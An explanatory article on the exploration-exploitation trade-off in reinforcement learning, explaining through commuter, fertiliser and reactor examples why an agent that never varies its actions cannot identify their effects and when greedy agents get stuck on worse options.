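# Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning: why an agent that never varies its actions cannot learn what they do

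## What are exploration, exploitation and the effect of an action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting and observing the results. After each action, the program receives a numerical score for how things went, and it must use these scores to improve because nobody tells it which action was right. It observes only the results of the actions it took, so its choices also determine what it can learn. Acting well now can therefore conflict with learning to act better later. Researchers call this conflict the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

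### The terms, in one commute

A woman drives to work every morning by either the highway or a back road. She is the *agent*, the one who makes decisions. The *state*, s, is what she knows when she sets out, such as the weekday and the weather. The *action*, a, is her choice of road. The *reward* is the number she wants to maximize, which here is 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she is late. Her *policy* is the rule by which she picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. Always taking the highway is also a policy, with π(highway|s) = 1 in every state.

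In many tasks, one decision affects the next. On a longer drive, the first turn determines which junction comes next, and a turn that saves a minute now may lead into roadworks later. The immediate reward is then a poor guide to what an action is worth. The *value* of an action, Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Each step of delay often multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent does not know Q and has only estimates from experience, which can be wrong.

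If today's choice of road doesn't affect the roads tomorrow, and every morning looks the same when she sets out, the problem reduces to a *bandit*, a repeated choice among actions, or *arms*, whose rewards are unknown and which do not change later states. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with two or more arms, each paying out at random around its own unknown average. Theorists like bandits because they can study the difficulty of learning without also having to deal with planning ahead.

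*Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best on present estimates. A *greedy agent* always does this. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn from it, even though another action looks better. Suppose the commuter has arrived on time on 55% of her highway mornings and guesses that she would be on time 50% of the time on the back road. Driving the highway is then exploitation, and trying the back road to see how it goes is exploration. If she had guessed 60% for the back road, taking it would have been exploitation. Whether a choice counts as exploration or exploitation depends on her estimates, which may be far from the truth.

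Suppose the truth is 55% for the highway and 70% for the back road. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Over T mornings,

regret = 0.70 × T − (expected number of on-time arrivals).

Over 200 working days, she would expect to arrive on time 140 times by the back road and 110 times by the highway. Her regret from always taking the highway is the difference, 30 on-time arrivals. If she alternated between the roads, she would expect 125 on-time arrivals and a regret of 15. Regret includes the loss from taking the worse road because she doesn't know it is worse, and the loss from taking it to find out. She can't calculate her regret because she doesn't know the back road's true on-time rate, but people who know both roads' true rates can use it to compare learning rules.

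The *action effect* is the difference in outcome between two actions taken in the same state, here 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 in favour of the back road. She drives only one road each morning and never sees how the other would have gone, so the effect has to be estimated from different mornings. The estimate requires a *contrast*, meaning data on at least two actions taken in comparable situations, though situations that look comparable in a record may not be.

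### Seeing an action and doing it

Suppose the commuter skips the experiment and relies on a neighbour's log instead. The neighbour drives to the same office, uses both roads, and records which road he took and whether he was on time. He listens to the traffic report before he leaves but doesn't record it. Traffic is clear on half of all mornings and heavy on the other half. He takes the highway on 90% of the clear mornings and 10% of the heavy ones.

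| | On time, clear traffic | On time, heavy traffic | On-time rate in the neighbour's log | On-time rate if the driver sets the road regardless of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Back road | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Nine in ten of his highway mornings were clear, so the highway's rate in the log is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83. Nine in ten of his back-road mornings were heavy, so the back road's rate is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.62. The highway looks 21 percentage points better in the log, but it is 15 points worse for a driver who does not hear the report, because she meets clear and heavy traffic equally often whichever road she picks. A longer log would make the estimates of 0.83 and 0.62 more precise but would not correct the error.

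The two right-hand columns show different probabilities, which have separate symbols in causal inference, the study of how to learn causes from data. P(y|a) is the probability of outcome y among cases in which action a occurred. P(y|do(a)) is the probability of y if someone sets the action to a, independently of the hidden causes of the outcome. Setting the action this way is called an *intervention*. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in assigning the first quantity to a level called "seeing" and the second to a level called "doing". The third level, "imagining", concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether she would have been on time this morning if she had taken the other road. An action effect belongs to the second level because it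 is a difference between averages under do(a), and an agent can learn it without answering third-level questions.

A hidden cause can also make an action appear to have no effect. In an artificial inventory problem by Bareinboim and colleagues, a store manager decides each day whether to order stock, and one unrecorded factor affects both his decision and the day's profit. When the store is empty, the recorded profit averages 0.1 on days when he ordered nothing. Their equations give the same average for days when he ordered, so the decision appears to make no difference. When the decision is set from outside, the average profit is 0.82 for ordering nothing and 0.18 for ordering. The record contains both actions in the same recorded state, but comparing them doesn't reveal the effect of ordering, because the hidden factor differed whenever the manager's action did.

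### Why an agent that randomises its own action intervenes

Now suppose the commuter chooses her route each morning by tossing a coin, which has no connection with the traffic. Traffic will be clear on half of her highway mornings and half of her back-road mornings, and heavy on the rest. Her plain on-time rates therefore settle at 0.55 and 0.70, the figures in the last column of the table. In her own data, P(y|a) equals P(y|do(a)), so simply comparing averages estimates the action effect.

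Bareinboim and colleagues put this formally. They describe an environment as a set of equations, one for each variable, together with hidden inputs. When an agent imposes its own policy, they delete the equation that used to set the action, along with the hidden input to that equation, and put the agent's rule in its place with fresh noise that is independent of everything else. All the other equations stay as they were. Nothing hidden then influences both the action and the outcome. In the inventory problem they check the consequence directly: once the agent's policy π sets the orders, the average reward given a state and an action equals the average reward under the intervention,

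E<sub>π</sub>[Y | S = s, X = x] = E[Y | S = s, do(X = x)],

where S is the stock, X the order and Y the profit.

Flipping a coin makes her choice of road independent of the traffic and makes sure that she drives both roads. The woman who always takes the highway also chooses without regard to the traffic, so the 55% she measures is a sound estimate of P(on time|do(highway)). But she has no estimate for the back road, so she cannot compare the two.

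The coin can also fail to isolate the effect of her choice. If she overrules it whenever the sky looks threatening and doesn't record the sky, her data will again contain a hidden cause. The coin doesn't have to be fair, though. If it sends her down the back road one morning in ten, she will learn about that road more slowly, but she will still learn the effect of taking it, as long as the odds depend on nothing outside her record.

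### Where the problem came from

The trade-off first appeared in medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, asked how to judge which of two treatments is better from small samples of patients, to help plan further research. He calculated the probability that one treatment's success rate exceeds the other's. Suppose one treatment has succeeded in three patients out of four and the other in two out of four, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. Thompson's formula, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reproduces, then gives a probability of 0.74 that the first treatment is better. A greedy doctor would now give everyone the first treatment, with about a one in four chance that it is the worse one.

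Thompson proposed instead to divide the next patients between the treatments in a proportion based on that probability, until more evidence came in. He did not think the plan optimal, but expected "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". The statistician Don Berry quotes this passage in an interview with Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), in *Celebrating 70*, and notes that Thompson wrote of fixing the *fraction* of patients on each treatment but did not quite say that chance should decide who gets which. The randomised clinical trial arrived only in the late 1940s. A doctor who fills a fixed fraction by judgement may send the frailer patients to one treatment, and then frailty influences both the treatment and the recovery, which is the same problem as in the neighbour's log.

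Two decades later the problem had a general mathematical form. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, observed that statisticians had usually fixed the size and composition of a sample before the experiment began, and asked what they could gain by using each observation to choose the next. One difficulty is that a short preliminary sample gives poor estimates, while a long one leaves too few observations in which to use them. Robbins called this kind of dilemma characteristic of all sequential design.

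Robbins's main example has two coins of unknown bias, a fixed number of tosses, and a dollar for every head. The player only has to choose which coin to toss next, and never has to say which is better. Robbins saw this as a simplified version of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". He scored a playing rule by its long-run loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", compared with a player who knows which coin is better and tosses only that one. This loss is regret divided by the number of tosses.

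A player who picks one coin at random and sticks to it never compares the two, and can lose 50 cents a toss on average. This worst case occurs when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. Alternating between the coins has the same worst case, because the player tries both equally often but ignores the results. Robbins then tried a simple rule that does respond to results, in which the player keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. Its worst loss is about 17.2 cents a toss, which occurs when one coin never lands heads and the other does so about 58.6% of the time. He also proved that the loss per toss can shrink to zero in the long run under a rule that returns to each coin more and more rarely but never stops returning. This holds for any two coins, and more generally for any two populations with well-defined averages. He did not know the best rule for a given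 number of tosses.

Control engineers faced the same conflict. Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), in which an automatic controller must steer a system while learning how it responds. In the abstract of *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described the controller's output as a mixture of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the plant, the machinery under control, to the desired state. The same command can serve both purposes, but the command that steers best given current knowledge may reveal little about the plant.

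Feldbaum's book *Optimal control systems* (1965) has separate chapters on passive and active accumulation of information by a controller. In the passive case the information arrives regardless of what the controller does, while in the active case the controller's actions affect what it learns. If the commuter had a phone app that reported the driving time on both roads every morning, she would be in the passive case. She could take the better-looking road each day and still discover that she was wrong about the other one. Without the app she is in the active case, because she learns about a road only by driving it.

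## Why can an agent that never varies its actions not learn what they do?

Suppose the commuter has taken the highway on 200 mornings, arriving on time 55% of the time, and has never taken the back road. Her record is consistent with the back road getting her to work on time always, never, or at any rate in between. Another 200 highway mornings would make the 55% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for the back road. The same holds for any agent that never varies its action in a state, however much data it collects.

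### The argument in steps

Suppose an agent keeps a record of its states, actions and rewards, and that each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of the whole record is a product with two factors for each time step t:

P(record) = ∏<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>) × P(r<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>).

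The factor π is the agent's own policy, and the other factor describes the environment the agent is trying to learn about. If π(a|s) = 0, the agent never takes action a in state s, so the product never includes the probabilities of what would follow. Suppose two models of the environment make the same predictions for every action the agent takes but different predictions for a in s. Any given record is equally probable under both models, so no statistical method can use it to choose between them. A Bayesian who starts with odds of two to one in favor of one model will still have those odds after a million steps. The outcome of a in s is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Without knowing that outcome, the agent cannot work out the effect of choosing a over another action.

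An agent can reach the right state and still not learn what its actions do there. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes an agent that always waits. It reaches the state in which two candidate environments differ, but never takes the action that would expose the difference. According to the same paper, a policy that covers every state-action pair in a Markov decision process identifies every parameter. If outcomes depend on the history that led to the state, the agent also needs the right combinations of history and action.

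### The positivity condition

To compare actions a and a′ in a state s, an agent has to visit s and have a nonzero probability of taking each action there (π(a|s) > 0 and π(a′|s) > 0). Statisticians call this requirement *positivity* or *overlap*. Any nonzero probability is enough if the agent can visit s an unlimited number of times, but an action with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand visits to s for each observation.

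Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study what happens when the condition fails. They want to estimate how well a new policy would do from data that an old policy produced. The data identify the part of the answer that comes from situations where the old policy sometimes took the action in question, but not the part that comes from situations where it never did. One standard estimation method divides by π(a|s), which is impossible when π(a|s) is zero. Another fits a model to the observed actions and extrapolates to the rest, which requires what Khan and colleagues call a "strong and unverifiable assumption".

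The commuter can only put bounds on the effect of switching to the back road. Its on-time rate lies between 0 and 1, and the highway's is 0.55, so the effect lies between −0.55 and +0.45. More highway mornings can shift this interval slightly, but it always has width 1 and contains zero, so she can never rule out that the roads are equally good.

Assuming that outcomes change smoothly between similar situations gives narrower bounds. Suppose she did take the back road in light rain, with an on-time rate of 0.70 at 2 mm, but never in heavy rain. If the rate changes by at most 0.05 for each millimetre, it lies between 0.50 and 0.90 at 6 mm. Her data cannot confirm that this limit holds in heavy rain, and the method needs some back-road mornings to start from. *DOLCE* (2025) describes another option, which is to evaluate a different policy that stays within the actions the data contain. The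 data can then support an estimate, but for that policy rather than the original one.

### One action, three models

Let the action now be a number x, such as a dose of fertiliser, and let the average outcome be α + βx. Here α is the average outcome at x = 0, and β is the effect of raising x by one unit. The true values are α = 2 and β = 3.

An agent that always plays x = 1 sees outcomes scattered around 5. It can learn to any precision that α + β = 5, but nothing more. The pairs (5, 0) and (7, −2) fit the data as well as the true pair (2, 3). At x = 2, the true pair predicts 8, while (5, 0) predicts 5 and (7, −2) predicts 3. A higher dose actually helps, but the agent's data are equally consistent with it doing nothing or doing harm, so the agent cannot tell whether to raise or lower the dose.

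The usual least-squares formula for the slope shows where the calculation breaks down:

β estimate = Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the actions and the outcomes. With every x<sub>i</sub> equal to 1, both sums are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

Many learning programs return an answer anyway. A common method starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts α and β to reduce the squared error. Because x is always 1, each adjustment changes both numbers by the same amount, so α − β never changes. A program that starts at (α, β) = (0, 0) ends at (2.5, 2.5) and predicts 7.5 at x = 2. One that starts at (4, 0) ends at (4.5, 0.5) and predicts 5.5. Both fit the data perfectly, so the estimate of β depends on the starting guess. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) warn in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*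 that such a program often gives no sign that other answers fit equally well.

An experiment leaves possible only the set of systems that would have produced its data. In the fertiliser example, this set is the line α + β = 5. After further experiments, only systems that lie in all the sets remain possible. If the agent plays x = 2 for a while and finds an average of 8, it learns that α + 2β = 8. The two lines cross only at (2, 3), so α = 2 and β = 3.

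### When the action changes all the time but follows the state

An agent can vary its actions constantly and still have no contrast. Consider a controller that holds a chemical reactor at a set temperature. Control engineers write x for the state, here the number of degrees above the target, and u for the action, here heating if positive and cooling if negative. The temperature follows

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise,

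where x′ is the deviation one step later, A is the share of a deviation that would remain without any action, and B is the effect of one unit of heating. The controller sets u = −Kx, so it cools harder the hotter the reactor gets. Putting this rule into the equation gives

x′ = (A − BK)x + noise.

We can therefore work out A − BK from the record, but not A or B separately. If A = 1, B = 0.5 and K = 1, half of each deviation disappears at every step. Two other pairs of values for A and B produce the same behaviour. The table shows what each model predicts when the reactor is 2 degrees too hot.

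| Model | A | B | Next deviation with the controller on (u = −2) | Next deviation with the controller off (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooling has no effect | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The reactor runs away if left alone | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An engineer who believed the second row would switch the controller off to save energy, and the reactor would then drift ever further from its target. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows that, in general, adding some E to B and EK to A does not change the record while K stays constant. In the table, E is −0.5 in the second row and 0.5 in the third.

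The controller used many different values of u, but only one at each temperature. At 2 degrees above the target it always chose −2, so π(a|s) was zero for every other action there. Comparing moments of strong and weak cooling therefore also means comparing a hot reactor with a cooler one.

The source of the variation matters in a related problem from power engineering. The current a factory draws depends on the voltage it receives, and that voltage depends on the current. *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives that a record of current and voltage reveals how the factory responds to voltage if the disturbances start elsewhere in the grid, and how the grid responds to the factory if they start inside the factory. If there are disturbances of both kinds, the record gives a weighted mixture of the two responses.

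Mao and He (2023), in *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics*, use this effect on purpose. They design controllers that respond to the state in fewer independent ways than possible, so that an adversary who records every input and output cannot work out how the system behaves.

### A small independent probe

The remedy is to add a signal d that has nothing to do with the temperature, so that u = −Kx + d. The equation becomes

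x′ = (A − BK)x + Bd + noise.

Suppose a coin toss sets d to +0.1 or −0.1 at each step. As with the commuter's coin, any difference between the two outcomes that persists over many tosses is the effect of the probe. On average, the next temperature is 0.2 × B higher after +0.1 than after −0.1. That difference is 0.1 degrees in the true model, zero if cooling has no effect, and 0.2 degrees in the runaway case. Once the engineer has B, they can calculate A from the known gain K and the measured value of A − BK.

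A larger probe gives an estimate of B faster but makes the temperature vary more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, a probe of size δ gives an estimate of B with a standard error of about 1/(δ√n) after n steps. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with a probe of 0.1 and 100 steps with a probe of 1. The smaller probe raises the variance of the temperature from 1.333 to 1.337, and the larger one to 1.667.

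Many effects arrive late or in stages, so the probe's pattern over time also matters. Suppose a burst of heating acts with strength b₁ after one step and b₂ after two. A constant probe reveals only b₁ + b₂, as in the fertiliser problem, and a probe that alternates between plus and minus reveals only b₁ − b₂. Engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* of order n if no weighted sum of its last n values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) express this condition by requiring the matrix of average products E[φφᵀ] to be positive definite, where φ = (d<sub>t−1</sub>, …, d<sub>t−n</sub>). The constant and alternating probes have order 1, while a sequence of fair coin tosses is persistently exciting of every order. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a broad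 class of linear systems under a fixed stabilising controller, a bounded probe of high enough order makes the system identifiable.

### Can known structure replace contrast?

One objection is that agents rarely start with no prior knowledge. If the agent with the fertiliser already knows that α = 2, it can work out from an average outcome of 5 at x = 1 that β = 3, although it has tried only one dose. Likewise, if the reactor's engineer knows that B = 0.5, they can work out from the record that A = 1. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) includes a worked example in which a record has too little information to determine the best controller when A and B are both unknown, but enough once B is known.

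This is correct, and it shows that the argument concerns what an agent can learn from its own data alone. α is the average outcome at x = 0, an action the agent has not taken, so someone must have measured it earlier or derived it from physics. The agent also assumes that the average outcome is a linear function of x. If the average were 2 + 3x², it would still be 5 at x = 1, but it would be 14 instead of 8 at x = 2.

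Structure can also help when a controller reacts late. Suppose the reactor's controller responds to the temperature one step ago, so that u = −Kx<sub>t−1</sub>. The next temperature is then Ax<sub>t</sub> − BKx<sub>t−1</sub> plus noise, and a regression on the last two temperatures can estimate A and BK separately. Hu and colleagues prove a general version, in which no probe is needed if the controller has enough delay or complexity relative to the system. In the simple case, the delay supplies a contrast because the controller acts differently at two moments with the same current temperature if their earlier temperatures differ. However, the engineer must know that the earlier temperature affects the next one only through the current temperature and the controller's action.

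### Comparing before and after

An agent could also stick to one action for a while and then switch. The commuter might take the highway all spring and the back road all summer. She would then have data on both roads, but she couldn't separate the effect of the road from the effect of the season. If traffic thins out in summer because schools close, she would attribute the time saved to the back road.

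If the reactor's engineer lowers K from 1 to 0.5, the share of a deviation that survives each step rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The equations A − B = 0.5 and A − 0.5B = 0.75 then give the correct values, A = 1 and B = 0.5. Yu and Ni prove that with a single input, any change of K over time is enough to determine A and B, while with several inputs the changes must cover every direction in which the controller can act. Their proof requires A and B to stay constant. If ageing equipment lowers A from 1 to 0.9 between the two periods, the second share is 0.65, and the same calculation gives A = 0.8 and B = 0.3, which are wrong for both periods.

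An agent could break the link between action and time by switching actions many times in random order, but it would then no longer be holding its action fixed. An agent whose policy changes as it learns also produces before-and-after comparisons, though the changes tend to get smaller as the policy settles.

### Can an agent act well without knowing the effects?

If the highway really were the better road, the commuter would lose nothing by never trying the other. An agent that acts optimally doesn't need to know why its actions are optimal, and in *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) works out when this ignorance is harmless. Liu considers a linear system like the reactor, possibly with several temperatures and controls, in which the agent is penalized for squared deviations and for control effort. The agent knows a nominal system close to the true one.

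Liu's example has two state variables and a nominal controller u = −0.3x₁. In the harmless variant, the action adds su to the second variable, where s is an unknown number, and the first variable adds 0.3sx₁. These terms cancel under the nominal controller, so the agent's data do not depend on s. The best controller is the same for every s, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. In the harmful variant, the action's effect on the first variable is 1 + s instead of 1, and the share of x₁ that persists is 0.6 + 0.3s instead of 0.6. These changes also cancel under the nominal controller, so the data still do not depend on s. But near s = 0 the best gain now rises by about 0.15 for each unit of s, and the nominal controller is no longer optimal.

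This distinction determines how much an agent must lose while learning. Liu considers systems that differ from the nominal one by an amount proportional to T<sup>−1/4</sup>, where T is the number of steps, and measures regret as the extra cost compared with an optimal controller. If some invisible change alters the best gain, the worst-case regret of every learning rule grows at least like √T. A suitable rule can keep worst-case regret to the order of log T if no invisible change alters the best gain. At 10,000 steps, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, though each bound also includes a constant factor.

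Ignorance is rarely harmless in these systems. Liu shows that it is harmless only if the matrix A is singular, which means that some part of the state vanishes within one step if the agent does nothing. *Data informativity* (2019) similarly shows that, apart from one special case, data sufficient to find the best linear controller also identify the whole system. But using the best controller does not by itself produce such data. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows that when A and B are both fully unknown and the agent follows the optimal policy, the number of independent directions in which the model can change without affecting the data is usually the number of state variables times the number of controls. For the reactor this is 1, the single number E.

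Competence at one task therefore proves little about what an agent knows, though competence at every task would prove more. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers someone who knows the best actions for every possible reward on states and actions. This knowledge determines how much better one action is than another when the same fixed policy follows both, but it doesn't determine the probabilities of the next state. The commuter has an answer for only one reward, punctuality. If she changes jobs and starts caring about fuel, she can't tell from her highway record which road to take. Even when only punctuality matters, a greedy agent can settle permanently on the worse road.

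### Why accurate predictions hide the gap

The three fertiliser models predict the outcome of x = 1 equally well. They will also score the same on fresh data from the same agent, because it still plays x = 1. A model can therefore have a low prediction error on the agent's data and still be wrong about every other action.

Self-driving cars raise this problem in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues give whether braking hard would avoid an accident as an example of a question about doing. A driving log records only one manoeuvre for each situation and what followed it. *ReSim* (2025) reports that models trained only on expert driving predict safe but inaccurate futures, and that the earlier model Vista fails to follow a specified steering command.

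*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compared how Vista and GEM handle routine and dangerous driving. Both models generate video of how a scene will continue, given the current view and the car's planned course. On routine driving, both produced realistic video and almost never showed a false collision. The experimenters then started the models half a second before impact in 100 recordings of real accidents, giving them the course the car actually took. Vista showed a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%, against 86% for a new model that had also learned from accident videos. Most often, the car in Vista's and GEM's videos left the course it had been given, for example by stopping in time. The new model showed more false collisions on routine clips from the accident collection, 8% against 2%.

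The routine data in this experiment lacked dangerous outcomes as well as dangerous manoeuvres, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing actions. A simulator can separate the two. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) reran 606 simulated traffic situations, each with twelve manoeuvres that the original driver had not chosen, such as braking or steering left at different strengths. The reruns matched the original situations closely, though not exactly. A model given only the situation predicted the car's future path with an average error of 4.24 metres, compared with 2.20 metres for a model also given the manoeuvre. In an ordinary log, where the manoeuvre largely follows from the situation, a model could ignore the manoeuvre and lose much less accuracy.

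Tests can check for this ignorance by including actions that the agent would not have taken. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) scores each model separately on the actions of the policy that produced its training data and on fresh random actions. The experiment varies how much of the training policy's action depends on the state and how much is independent noise, while keeping the overall spread of actions the same. The policies range from pure feedback, like the reactor's controller without a probe, to pure noise.

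## When does always taking the best-looking action leave an agent stuck?

An agent can try every action and still give up on the best one. Suppose a bandit has two arms, where arm A pays 1 with probability 0.7, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay 0. A greedy agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average so far, choosing at random if the averages are equal.

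With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A pays 0 on its first pull and B pays 1. The agent then pulls B. B's average drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it includes one success, so the agent never pulls A again and A's average stays at 0. From then on the agent loses an average of 0.2 a round compared with always pulling A. Averaged over all outcomes of the first two pulls, the expected loss is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 a round, or 300 over 10,000 rounds.

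The agent can also get stuck when both arms pay 0 at first, which happens with probability 0.15. It then picks at random until one of them pays, and stays with that arm for good. B pays first in 0.5/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 42%, of these cases, which adds 0.06 to the probability of ending on the worse arm. If both arms pay 1 at first, a later run of failures can still push A's average below B's. The agent then returns to A only if B's average falls below A's, which stays fixed while the agent plays B.

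Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, reduce all these cases to comparing the lowest value each arm's running average would ever reach if the arm were pulled forever. Ties aside, the greedy agent ends up on the arm whose lowest value is higher. One early dip in the better arm's average can therefore leave the agent on the worse arm. The agent keeps pulling an arm it overrates, so new results correct the average, but it stops pulling an arm it underrates, so that error remains.

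Zhou and colleagues drew 100 pairs of arms with success rates between 0.01 and 0.99, and ran each learning method 5,000 times on each pair. The table gives the average regret.

| Method | After 1,200 rounds | After 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 7.92 |
| Greedy with imaginary starting results | 4.16 | 5.54 |

The greedy agent loses about 0.035 a round at both lengths, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Regret grows much more slowly with Thompson sampling, a modern form of Thompson's 1933 proposal that picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far.

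The method in the last row scores each arm by (successes + α)/(pulls + β), which adds α imaginary successes in β imaginary pulls. With α = β = 3, the unlucky start above gives A a score of 3/4 and B a score of 4/4. B's score then sinks towards 0.5, and once it drops below 0.75 the agent goes back to A. The agent is greedy with respect to these inflated scores, but it explores in the sense that it sometimes picks the arm with the lower plain average. Any fixed α and β leave some chance of ending on the worse arm, but that chance shrinks exponentially as the imaginary counts grow. The version in the table adjusts both numbers as data come in.

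### Does more data at the start help?

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study this question using the example of online customers choosing between two products. Each product starts with N₀ reviews. Each customer reads all earlier reviews of both products, buys the one with the better average, and leaves a review. Together, the customers behave like a greedy agent.

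If the products succeed at the rates of arms A and B, ten bad reviews in a row for the better one have a probability of 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But customers can get stuck with far less bad luck. After ten reviews each, the worse product has the higher average about 12% of the time, and in some of those cases its average never falls far enough for anyone to try the other. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability that no later customer buys the better product is at least of the order of

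(1/√N₀) × e<sup>−cN₀Δ²</sup>,

where Δ is the gap between the two success rates and c is a constant. If the gap is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor hardly matters, and quadrupling the starting data only halves the bound. With a larger gap, more starting data lowers the bound quickly. The same bound holds if customers mark down products with few reviews.

Customers who expect to buy several times have a reason of their own to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives each person a short run of decisions, with a small cost for each try and the option of skipping a turn. Whatever the fixed length of the run, there is a positive probability that people try the better option only a limited number of times and then ignore it forever, even if thousands more people follow. Once an option's record looks bad enough,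 testing it isn't worth the cost to someone with only a few decisions to make, although later customers would benefit.

Taking the best-looking action every time does not always leave an agent stuck. For example, suppose there are two options whose payoffs involve no chance, and each person chooses twice but cares only about the better result. The first person tries both options, and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

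### Decoys and self-identifiability

In these examples, the agent learns nothing about one arm by pulling the other. An agent that knows how the arms are related may do better. If it knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.2, then pulling B alone will eventually show that A's rate is 0.7, and the agent will switch.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out which kinds of prior knowledge are enough to keep a greedy agent from getting stuck. Their agent starts with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. Each candidate gives an average reward for every arm. In each round, the agent finds the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on the data so far and pulls the arm that is best under that candidate. Rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around their averages. Here is an example with three arms and three candidates.

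| Candidate | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Decoy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| Third candidate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | C |

A *decoy* is a candidate model that gives the correct average for the arm it ranks best, even though another arm is truly better. The second row is a decoy because B's true average reward is 0.5. An agent that relies on this model pulls B, gets the results it expected, and has no reason to pull anything else. The third candidate is not a decoy, because an agent that relies on it pulls C expecting an average of 0.6, gets an average of 0.3, and soon drops the model.

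A problem is *self-identifiable* if, for every arm that isn't the best, the arm's true average and the list of candidates are enough to rule it out as the best. This means the problem has no decoys. The problem in the table isn't self-identifiable, because an average of 0.5 for B is consistent with B being the best arm.

Suppose the agent starts with one sample of each arm. The truth and the decoy differ only on A, where the mean reward is 0.8 under the truth and 0.2 under the decoy. There is a 38% chance that A's sample falls below the midpoint of 0.5. The decoy then fits the data better than the truth, and no result from B or C can change that, so the agent never pulls A again. Results from B and C eventually rule out the third candidate, and the agent settles on B, earning 0.3 less per round than the best arm would give.

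If the decoy's value for B is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the problem becomes self-identifiable. After the same unlucky sample of A, the agent pulls B expecting 0.7 but gets 0.5 on average. As these errors accumulate, the true model eventually fits the observed rewards better than the decoy does, and the agent switches to A.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that these two outcomes cover every problem of this kind. Let K be the number of arms and T₀ the number of samples the agent starts with. Let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference between the truth and any other candidate on any arm. If the problem is self-identifiable, the expected regret after t rounds is at most

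T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t),

where O(log t) stands for something that grows no faster than a multiple of log t. This holds for any starting data. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, there is some probability p > 0 that it pulls the decoy's best arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

(t − T₀) × p × (the average reward of the best arm − that of the decoy's best arm).

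The proof of the first half follows the modified example. Once the agent has pulled a worse arm often enough, the arm's average reward is within Γ/2 of its true value. Any candidate with a different value for that arm then fits worse than the truth, so the best-fitting candidate must have the right value for that arm. By self-identifiability, the arm isn't the best one under that candidate, so the agent stops pulling it.

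For the second half, Slivkins and colleagues consider two unlucky events. In one, the starting samples of all the other arms fall close to the decoy's values. In the other, the running average of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value forever. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different arms, so there is a positive probability that both occur. When they do, the decoy fits best in every round.

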